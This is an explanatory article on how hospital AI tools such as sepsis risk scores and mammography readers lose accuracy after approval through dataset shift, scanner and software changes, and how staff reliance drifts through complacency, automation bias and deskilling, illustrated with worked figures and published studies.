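# Automation drift in hospital AI systems and how it is detected

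## What is automation drift in a hospital?

Automation drift is a gradual change in how an AI tool behaves, or in how people use it, after a hospital has tested and approved it. For example, a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might be right in about one warning out of three when the hospital tests it and in only one out of seven a few years later. Or the warnings might be as accurate as ever, but the nurses have stopped checking each one at the bedside. In both cases, the original test results no longer describe what happens on the ward.

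"Automation drift" is a descriptive phrase that appears in no standard vocabulary. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines data drift in its glossary of AI terms but has no entry for automation drift. Researchers who study the tool itself write of model drift, performance drift or dataset shift, and they use these terms loosely. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how people monitor AI devices in real use, treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as synonyms. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, use model drift for the loss of performance and data shift for one of its causes. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, make a similar distinction between dataset shift, which is change over time in patients, clinical practice and information systems, and performance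 drift, which is the resulting loss of accuracy.

Most terms for the human side of automation drift are older than hospital AI. Automation complacency means checking a system less after finding that it is usually right. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes it as a general expectation that the technology will work, held without knowing whether it will. Practical drift is the slow departure of daily work from written procedure. Neither term covers everything that can change when staff work with an AI tool for years, and people are still coining new ones. *Humanistic Meaning-Making and Behavioral Governance in AI-Mediated Nursing Care* (Hsieh, 2026) provisionally proposes "AI-mediated behavioral drift" for gradual shifts in nurses' attention, trust, documentation and escalation.

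### The tools, and what approval fixes

Most of the research concerns risk scores. A risk score uses data from a patient's electronic record, such as age, laboratory results and past admissions, to estimate the chance of sepsis, readmission, death or another event. The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI of this general kind within their record systems in 2024. Image readers mark suspicious areas on X-rays, mammograms and other scans, or sort urgent cases from the rest. Five radiology societies warned in a 2024 joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, that users should expect such tools to get worse over time, and asked for a fresh evaluation at least once a year.

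Tools built on language models produce text such as record summaries, draft clinical notes and explanations for patients. In a survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% already had generative AI in their record systems in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. A drafted note has no single right answer and usually no score, so the accuracy measures below are poorly suited to these tools.

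When a hospital approves a tool, it approves a particular model, the formula or network that turns inputs into outputs. For a risk score or an image reader, it also sets a threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alert or recommends action. The evidence behind the approval covers only certain patients and a certain use. If the hospital tested a score on adult inpatients as a prompt for nurses to look again, that evidence doesn't support using the score to decide which children go home.

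Many of these models are "locked", so the same input always gives the same output and use does not alter the model. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* points out that even a locked system can degrade if the setting around it changes. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large health organisation, selected because their model, threshold and intended use stayed the same throughout. None maintained the performance it had shown in validation.

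Some AI systems also change after a hospital approves them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis of FDA-approved radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software-version updates. A deliberate update is not drift, but it can leave the hospital relying on tests of an earlier version.

### Measuring accuracy: 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 (5%) have the illness it looks for. The tool has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it gives an alert for 80% of ill patients, so it flags 40 of them and misses 10. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it gives no alert for 90% of well patients, so the other 10% of the 950 well patients produce 95 false alerts. Of the 135 alerts in total, 40 are correct, or about 30%. This share is called the positive predictive value, and a nurse answering the alerts experiences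 it directly.

Now let the illness become rarer, so that only 2% of patients have it, and change nothing else.

| Per 1,000 patients | 5% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 50 | 20 |
| True alerts (80% of the ill) | 40 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 4 |
| Well patients | 950 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of the well) | 95 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 14% |

The model is the same, and so are its sensitivity and specificity, yet the share of correct alerts has halved. In general, if a fraction p of patients is ill, and the tool has sensitivity s and specificity c, the positive predictive value is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)). When p is small the well patients swamp the sum. (Real cases are less tidy, because an illness that becomes rarer may also become milder or harder to spot, and then s and c move too.)

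Two other measures matter, and this change affects only one of them. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a tool that gives only an alert or no alert, the chance that the ill patient gets an alert and the well one does not is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. In another 26% of pairs, both patients get the same result. By convention, each tie counts as half, which adds 0.13 and makes the AUC 0.85. The calculation doesn't use the proportion of ill patients, so the AUC is the same before and after the change.

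Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20% should turn out to have the condition. Suppose the tool prints "30% risk" beside every alert, and at first about 30% of those patients are ill. After the illness becomes rarer, 114 patients carry the label, which implies about 34 ill patients, but only 16 are ill. The tool still ranks patients as well as before, but the risk it prints is now about twice the observed rate. Kopanitsa found that calibration slipped consistently in the four deployed systems, often before any detectable fall in the AUC. A hospital that monitors only the AUC can therefore miss errors in the risks its staff see.

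Something close to the 1,000-patient example happened in the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs a risk score on more than five million veterans. The score estimates the chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and several offices treat the top tenth of patients as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original formula to the patients of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the scores with patients' outcomes by the following March. The share of high-risk flags that proved correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false flags rose by an estimated 18,288. Sensitivity was near 48% in both the first and last years. Over the same period, the outcome became less common, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients. Because the score always flags a tenth of patients,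 that decline alone would lower the share of correct flags from 18.3% to about 14.5%, nearly the whole drop.

### Drift in the tool and drift in its use

Performance drift is the part of automation drift that occurs in the tool, as its outputs become less accurate over time. Use drift occurs in people and organisations, as they check the tool less, ignore it more, or apply it to purposes that nobody tested. The two types need different fixes. New data and a new threshold may correct a score that has lost its calibration, but they will not help if ward staff have stopped reading the alerts.

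Use drift can occur without changing any of the tool's accuracy figures. If the staff in the example come to dismiss half of the 40 correct alerts unread, only 20 of the 50 ill patients benefit from the tool. Its sensitivity in practice is then 40%, but checking its outputs against the patients' outcomes still gives 80%. The FDA's glossary entry on monitoring AI in use covers misuse as well as loss of performance.

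Use drift can also be mistaken for performance drift. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee runs a model that estimates each patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Davis and colleagues tracked how many flagged patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. In the model's first year, the median monthly figure was 19. It jumped in February 2021, after the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population, and the median from then on was 136. Among the original patients, it was only 22. Davis and colleagues present the jump as performance drift, though they add that the higher figure may still be acceptable to the clinics. It fits better under use drift, because the main change was in which patients the hospital applied the model to.

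The Vanderbilt case suggests a workable test, which is to measure the tool again on the patients and for the purpose in its original approval. If it performs as well as it did then, the change is in how people use it. If it performs worse, the tool itself has drifted. For example, if a ward starts entering vital signs at the end of the shift instead of at the bedside, the risk score works from old numbers and becomes less accurate for the patients it was approved for. Kopanitsa calls this workflow-induced drift. It counts as performance drift because the outputs have become less accurate, even though people caused the change.

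### Gradual, sudden, or poor from the start

Researchers use "drift" for both gradual and abrupt changes. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) suggest that gradual drift might unfold over roughly five to ten years, and abrupt drift within days or weeks. An ageing population can cause gradual drift, while a software update to mammography equipment can cause abrupt drift. They cite one such update that tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests. Guan and colleagues regard gradual drift as the subtler problem because it may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

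Yearly figures can hide whether drift was gradual or sudden. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in any measure of the veterans' score between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes ran into the first weeks of the pandemic, the share of correct flags had fallen to 15.7%. Describing this as a fall over five years makes the decline sound gradual.

A tool can also perform poorly from its first day, even if nothing in the hospital changes over time. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a paper on eye care, distinguishes temporal drift from "setting drift", a mismatch between the place where developers trained a model and the place where a hospital uses it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which underestimates the risk in a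 hospital where 20% do.

A hospital cannot tell these faults apart from the statistics alone. Guan and colleagues use the same formula for both comparisons and change only the reference data, which come from another site's patients in one case and the same site's earlier patients in the other. A hospital that did not measure the tool on its own patients at the start therefore cannot tell whether a weak result means the tool has declined or has always performed that poorly there. It can get that first measurement from a silent run, in which it records the tool's outputs but does not show them to clinicians.

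### When a change is large enough to matter

Any tool's figures vary from month to month, so somebody has to decide when a change counts as drift. The review by Rotalinti and colleagues is the most direct attempt at a rule. It reports the consensus of a working group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and made up of regulators, clinicians, data scientists and industry representatives. The group assesses an observed drift by its velocity, magnitude, cause and impact.

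Velocity includes the direction of drift as well as its speed. A loss of sensitivity means missed diagnoses, and a loss of specificity means needless tests and worry. An unexpected improvement is also worth investigating because it shows that the tool no longer behaves as it did in testing. To find the cause, the group suggests first confirming that performance has fallen, then looking for changes in the patients or the measurements, and then checking whether the definition or recording of the outcome has changed. Impact includes harm to patients, legal duties, data protection, unequal effects on particular groups, and workload. Drift that poses little clinical danger can still matter if it disadvantages one group of patients.

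The group wants two limits on the magnitude of drift set in advance: a warning level that prompts closer attention and an action level that prompts intervention. A sudden, large drift in a tool for diagnosis or triage might justify suspending it, investigating urgently and notifying the authorities. A slow, small drift in a screening tool might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration, which adjusts the scores or threshold to current data without rebuilding the model.

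Rotalinti and colleagues give no numerical limits. They hold that the magnitude of drift has no universal unit and that the limits depend on the clinical setting. A screening programme can tolerate more false positives, while a triage tool needs tight limits because even a small rise in missed cases can hurt people. They also expect hospitals and manufacturers to revise the limits, since harm may appear some time after the drift that caused it. This advice is reasonable, but it is expert judgement, and no one has yet shown that hospitals that follow it catch more harmful drift.

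It also depends heavily on the unit chosen. The group lists a fall in AUC, a shift in calibration error, and the number of patients whose care would change as possible measures of magnitude. In the 1,000-patient example, the printed risk goes from accurate to double what it should be, but AUC doesn't fall at all, so no limit on the fall in AUC would trigger a warning.

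## Why does a tool get worse when nobody has changed it?

A locked model can get worse because its accuracy depends on the patients as well as on its fixed rule. If different kinds of patients arrive, or the hospital records their data differently, the same rule can make more mistakes.

Some notation makes the possible causes easier to separate. Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient, such as age, blood results or the pixels of a mammogram. Let y be the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines dataset shift as a difference in this joint distribution between two sets of data, such as a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The distribution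 can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the mix of patients, p(y) is how common the outcome is, and p(y|x) is the risk for a patient with particular inputs. A risk score estimates p(y|x) as it stood when the developers collected their data.

### Changes in patients, outcomes and risk

A change in p(x) is called covariate shift. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes one in a hospital's operating theatres. During the first wave, the hospital did fewer planned operations, patients were in poorer health before surgery, and departments that do more urgent work made up a larger share of cases. After the second wave, the mix had almost returned to its earlier state, so this kind of shift can partly reverse on its own.

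A new mix of patients does not necessarily make a score wrong. If the model had captured p(y|x) perfectly, every new patient would still get the right risk. In practice, a model is least reliable for the kinds of patient its developers rarely saw, and a shift can bring in more of them. The AUC also depends on how much patients differ from one another. If a ward starts to admit only very sick people, their scores bunch together and the patients are harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 models of heart disease risk whose median AUC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data. About a third of that loss came from the new patients being more alike. The test compared different datasets rather than different years, but the AUC would also fall in a hospital whose patients became more alike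 over time.

A change in p(y) is known as label shift. The 1,000-patient example, in which the illness fell from 5% to 2% of patients, is label shift in its pure form: ill patients and well patients look the same as before, and only their proportions change. Bayes' rule gives the exact effect. If the share of ill patients goes from π to π′, then

new odds of illness = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

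In the example, the multiplier is about 0.39, which lowers the risk after an alert from 30% to 14%. Every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, did not change.

The veterans' risk score came close to this pattern. Kolla and colleagues also examined its inputs and found pronounced shifts in 19 of them, mainly in veterans' use of health services, laboratory results and vital signs. But when they rebuilt the score without the inputs they suspected, it drifted just as much. This again suggests that the falling rate of admissions and deaths was the main cause.

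Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), meaning the same inputs now imply a different risk. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* lists new treatments and changes in preventive care among the causes of drift, and either can cause concept drift. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a hospital that intervenes earlier, so fewer patients deteriorate from the same physical state.

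EuroSCORE, a formula for predicting death in hospital after heart surgery, is a well-documented case. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, the death rate had fallen to 2.8% but the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

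Those figures almost certainly reflect a change in the relation between risk factors and death, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. Neither covariate shift nor label shift alone explains them. The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which should have meant more deaths. If the only change had been that fewer patients died, the average prediction should have fallen too, since fewer patients would have resembled those who die.

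The categories overlap. Label shift also changes p(y|x), but it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Other forms of concept drift can raise the risk of some patients and lower that of others, which also makes the tool worse at ranking patients by risk.

### Changes in the data supply

A model works from patient records, which can change even when the patients do not. Suppose a hospital adopts a new set of diagnosis codes, but its risk score still adds points for the old diabetes code. That code stops appearing, so every patient with diabetes now gets the score of someone without it. In the notation above, p(x) has changed because the old code is gone. p(y|x) has also changed, because the patients without that code now include people who have diabetes.

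*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists a switch of laboratory hardware among the events that can make predictions fail. For example, if a new analyser reads creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 10% higher than the old one, a score that uses creatinine will suddenly rate kidney function as worse across the whole hospital.

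Better data can also make a model perform worse. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this may happen when staff measure a model's inputs more carefully than the developers did. In the surgical study, anaesthetists began recording a standard rating of patients' general health more often once the pandemic started, and continued to do so. If a model's formula gives weight to a missing rating, recording more ratings changes its scores.

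Kopanitsa compared these causes in the four deployed systems. Worsening performance was more strongly and consistently associated with changes in which data were available, and how quickly they arrived, than with changes in the patients. This evidence comes from one organisation and does not establish cause, but it suggests that a hospital should check its own computer systems and working habits before looking for changes in its patients.

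### A scanner upgrade in Aberdeen

In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and the service recalls some women for further tests. The upgrade mentioned earlier, which tripled an AI system's recall rate, took place in this setting.

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, retrospectively ran a commercial system called Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women screened in the Aberdeen region between April 2016 and March 2019, so the AI affected nobody's care. Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the threshold its manufacturer had set in advance, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Yet its AUC was 0.95. The threshold had never suited the local scanners, so this first problem was not drift.

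The manufacturer then used part of the data to set a local threshold, and a second problem appeared. Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five scanners, each time on a different date, although its version stayed the same throughout. The researchers checked the information stored with the images and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the scanners' software. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. The first human reader's monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before and from 2.5% to 7.9% afterwards.

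Because the scanners were upgraded on different dates, this is unusually good evidence that the upgrades were the cause. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the scanners at once, rather than each one after its upgrade. De Vries and colleagues could not identify what in the images had affected the AI. The upgrade included several enhancements that might alter an image's appearance, but human readers did no worse after it.

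The remedy was to use a threshold of 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for images from after it. On the 45,444 examinations kept back for testing, this cut the recall rate from 48.3% at the original threshold to 13.0%. The AI would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, 21 fewer than before, but it would also have made about 16,000 fewer recalls. Its recall rate was still well above the first reader's 5.4% and the 9% that UK standards accept for a service with two readers.

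### How ranking can hold while the threshold fails

A tool can have an AUC of 0.95 and still recall nearly half of all women, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the recall rate depends on how many scores are above a fixed threshold.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 50 score above the recall threshold of 0.30, and another 70 score between 0.20 and 0.30. A software upgrade then makes every image look slightly more suspicious and adds 0.10 to every score. Now 120 women score above the threshold, and the recall rate has risen from 5% to 12%. The order of the women's scores hasn't changed, so the AUC stays the same. Raising the threshold to 0.40 picks out the original 50 women again.

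Any change that preserves the order of the scores does not affect the AUC, and a new threshold can undo its effect on recalls. Recalls in screening are especially sensitive to such changes because almost all the women are healthy, so even a small rise in scores can push many of them above the threshold.

Real shifts are less uniform. If only some scanners have the upgrade, a healthy woman on an upgraded scanner can score higher than a woman with cancer on one without it. The AUC for the whole service then falls, even if the tool ranks women on each scanner as well as before. No single threshold suits both groups of scanners, which is why the Aberdeen data needed two thresholds.

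### Google's system in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in current NHS work. The researchers first tested Google's mammography system on past examinations of 115,973 women from five UK services. The system detected more cancers than the first human reader and recalled slightly more women (6.5% against 5.5%). They then connected it to two London services in a silent run that began in late 2023 and covered 9,266 women.

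The team had chosen the thresholds using mammograms from around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98, the same as in the older data. (The silent run included only 73 cancers, so a small loss of ranking could have escaped notice.)

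Kelly and colleagues had expected to adjust the thresholds, and decided in advance that the AI's recall rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After the adjustment, the first service just met that target (6.7% for the AI against 4.7% for the first reader), but the second did not (10% against 4.7%). Recall rates also varied widely from week to week, so it is hard to choose a threshold from two weeks of data.

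They attribute the problem to several changes during the eight-year gap: newer scanners, more selective human readers and a different mix of cases. The older data give the scanner explanation some support, because the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those scanned on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia. Aberdeen also used the Selenia Dimensions, and Mia's manufacturer had previously calibrated its system on other scanners, including the Lorad Selenia. Two AI systems from different companies therefore recalled too many women on the same newer scanner, which suggests that something in the images was responsible, although neither study isolated the scanner's effect.

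A new threshold does not always solve the problem. The University of St. Gallen's *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026) describes a test of a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three devices. Setting a separate threshold for each device reduced the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third, but performance on one device remained poor, possibly because the AI ranked that device's images badly, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

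### When the manufacturer changes the tool

Sometimes someone outside the hospital has changed the tool. An update from the manufacturer can make the hospital's own tests out of date.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, measured the effect of one such update. They ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography system, on the same 117,709 examinations from two Norwegian screening centres. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after the woman has been cleared.

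| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Examinations with a score of 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| Radiologists' false alarms with a score of 10 (of 3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better overall, but many individual scores changed in ways the totals don't show. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10, while 11 fell below it. Both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least intermediate suspicion, so not all of them were obscure cases. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10, while 24 fell below it, so the total barely changed even though nearly a quarter of these women crossed that threshold.

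In this sample, the update would also add 642 second readings at a clinic that gives a second human reader only to examinations with a score of 10. Larsen and colleagues could not tell whether the new version would lead to more unnecessary recalls, because they had no record of radiologists using it. All the images also came from one make of scanner, and the Aberdeen results suggest that the figures might differ on another.

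### Risk scores over several years

The longest studies of drift concern risk scores, and they often find that calibration declines while ranking holds steady. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. The AUC, which measures ranking, stayed at roughly 0.75 for all seven models, but their calibration declined because they increasingly overestimated the risk.

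Over the period, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. By the formula for label shift, that fall alone would lower a true risk of 20% to about 16.5%. Davis and colleagues found a strong link between the falling rate and the growing overestimates. But the overestimates grew steadily in the regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, and stayed small in the random forest and neural network models, which can represent more complicated patterns. This difference emerged as the relations between risk factors and kidney injury changed, which is concept drift.

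*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis from the same year, reports a similar pattern for models that predict death within 30 days of admission. One type of regression, which keeps its weights closer to zero, drifted about as little as the random forest, so slowing this kind of drift does not always require a more complicated model.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, found a case where the ranking also got worse. They trained models on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients, up to 2019. The largest loss was in predicting sepsis, where the old model's AUC on patients from 2017 to 2019 was 0.090 lower than that of a model trained on patients from those years.

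Guo and colleagues illustrated this with 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alert set at a predicted risk of 10%. The model would miss four of the 11 and raise 25 false alarms on patients from its own period, compared with five missed cases and 32 false alarms on later patients. In Aberdeen, the preset threshold gave too many recalls but missed very few cancers, so a higher threshold could reduce recalls while missing more cancers. In Boston, missed cases and false alarms both increased, so a new threshold could reduce one only by increasing the other further.

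A model used at a US cancer centre estimates each outpatient's chance of dying within 180 days and prompts doctors to consider a conversation about future care when the risk is 10% or more. Parikh and colleagues (2022), in *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer*, found that the number of patients it identified as high-risk fell substantially during the pandemic and stayed down. They suggest that a drop in laboratory testing contributed. The model's overall discrimination (the ability to rank patients) and calibration did not decline markedly.

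Preliminary figures from 237,336 visits show how missing tests could have this effect. The share of visits with a high-risk flag fell from 34.7% before the pandemic to 28.2% in the second half of 2020, although overall mortality was similar. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for visits where the patient had no recent blood tests and 14.0% for other visits. Much of that gap may be real, because doctors order fewer tests for healthier people. But if a patient misses a blood test because of a pandemic, a low score is falsely reassuring. The share of deaths that the model failed to flag also rose, from 41.0% to 57.5%. This is hard to reconcile with stable calibration, because lower scores with unchanged mortality should make calibration worse. The fall in the number of flags is therefore more certain than the number of patients the model wrongly missed.

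Small calibration errors can also add up. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. The model predicts which patients will need admission, and the sum of its predictions forecasts the number of beds required. They then simulated its use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The AUC averaged 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 in the training data, but the average forecast was wrong by 7.4 beds a day, compared with almost zero in the training data. With about 208 visits a day, that is an error of less than four percentage points per patient, which would hardly matter to a doctor assessing one person but does matter to the manager who has to find the beds. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds.

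### Models that stayed stable

Some models do not deteriorate, or do so without consequences. The veterans' score showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland in which four models for predicting death in hospital remained effective for more than a year before gradually declining. They also describe a UK study of heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 that found strong evidence of decline in its five models, so what a model predicts is a poor guide to how long it will remain effective.

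*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models that predict kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals. Their AUC did not change significantly over the years. Calibration seemed to shift for sepsis and delirium, but too little to affect the models' clinical usefulness in a decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones.

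Some models did not get worse even during the pandemic. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a lung cancer model that kept its calibration in later patients without any adjustment, with an AUC of 0.840. The model uses only information available at diagnosis. This may have helped because later changes in testing and treatment cannot alter its inputs, but the study did not test this explanation.

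Researchers also do not know how to train a model that will stay accurate over time. In the Boston data, the models for death and for the need for a ventilator lost less performance than the sepsis model, and Guo and colleagues did not investigate why. They tested several training methods meant to make a model rely on patterns that stay the same over time. None was substantially better than ordinary training on the same years of data, and some of the resulting models were worse.

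## How does the way staff use a tool change, and how can that be measured?

Use drift can make a tool less useful even if its accuracy holds. It takes four main forms. Staff can check the tool's outputs less carefully, dismiss more of them unread, or lose some of the skill they had before they started using the tool. The hospital can also extend the tool to patients and decisions that nobody tested it on, as Vanderbilt did with its suicide-risk model.

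Less checking and more dismissal sound like opposites, but both are reactions to experience. A radiologist whose AI has been right hundreds of times in a row has little reason to doubt it, while a nurse who keeps answering false alarms has little reason to hurry to the next one. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. (Kaiser Permanente told the magazine that it tests its AI monitoring tools rigorously and monitors them continuously.)

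### Why checking fades

Psychologists studied automation complacency in aviation long before hospitals had AI. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to deal with a fault. Volunteers whose automation was equally reliable throughout noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. The lapses appeared when volunteers had other tasks to do at the same time, as staff on a busy ward usually do, and largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job.

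Airline pilots went through a similar change in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots made them supervisors. According to AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, pilots at first missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skills. The industry needed research, redesign and new training to limit these problems.

Complacency affects individuals, but a whole organisation can also drift without anyone being lazy. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook argued that each unit had adapted the written rules to its own daily work but assumed that the others still followed the original rules. These local habits were sensible and caused no trouble for a long time. Snook called this process practical drift. In a hospital, a ward might stop confirming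 the AI's low-risk results by hand, while the department that receives its patients assumes that the ward still confirms them all.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a drift in standards. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and flights continued. They gradually came to expect a fault that had first surprised them. Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's rules.

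A hospital could likewise come to tolerate more missed cancers from an AI without anyone deciding to, if a committee reviews every miss and usually finds that the patient came to no harm. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance for drift in the tool, and setting a limit on missed cancers in advance would help here too.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Complacency causes harm when the tool is wrong. A good tool is rarely wrong, so researchers studying this harm usually have to introduce errors themselves.

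In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on the standard scale of suspicion, next to a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The incorrect ratings include any errors the radiologists made on their own, as well as those they made by following the AI.

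Psychologists call the tendency to follow a wrong suggestion automation bias. The mammogram experiment measured it over a single set of images, so it shows how easily an AI can mislead readers but gives little evidence about whether they become easier to mislead after years of use.

Newer experiments have found the same weakness with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their diagnostic score averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so such training is not enough protection. Redacción Médica's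 *El riesgo de 'deskilling' médico* (2026) describes a similar danger for trainee doctors in Spain, who are more exposed to a model's failures when they hand it complex tasks.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that doctors might lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

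Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so afterwards the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, and the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while doctors got used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

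| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies with an adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same in both periods, at about six per 100 colonoscopies, although with such small numbers a change could easily be missed.

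Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's marks and were less attentive without them. In one experiment they cite, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. In another, mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

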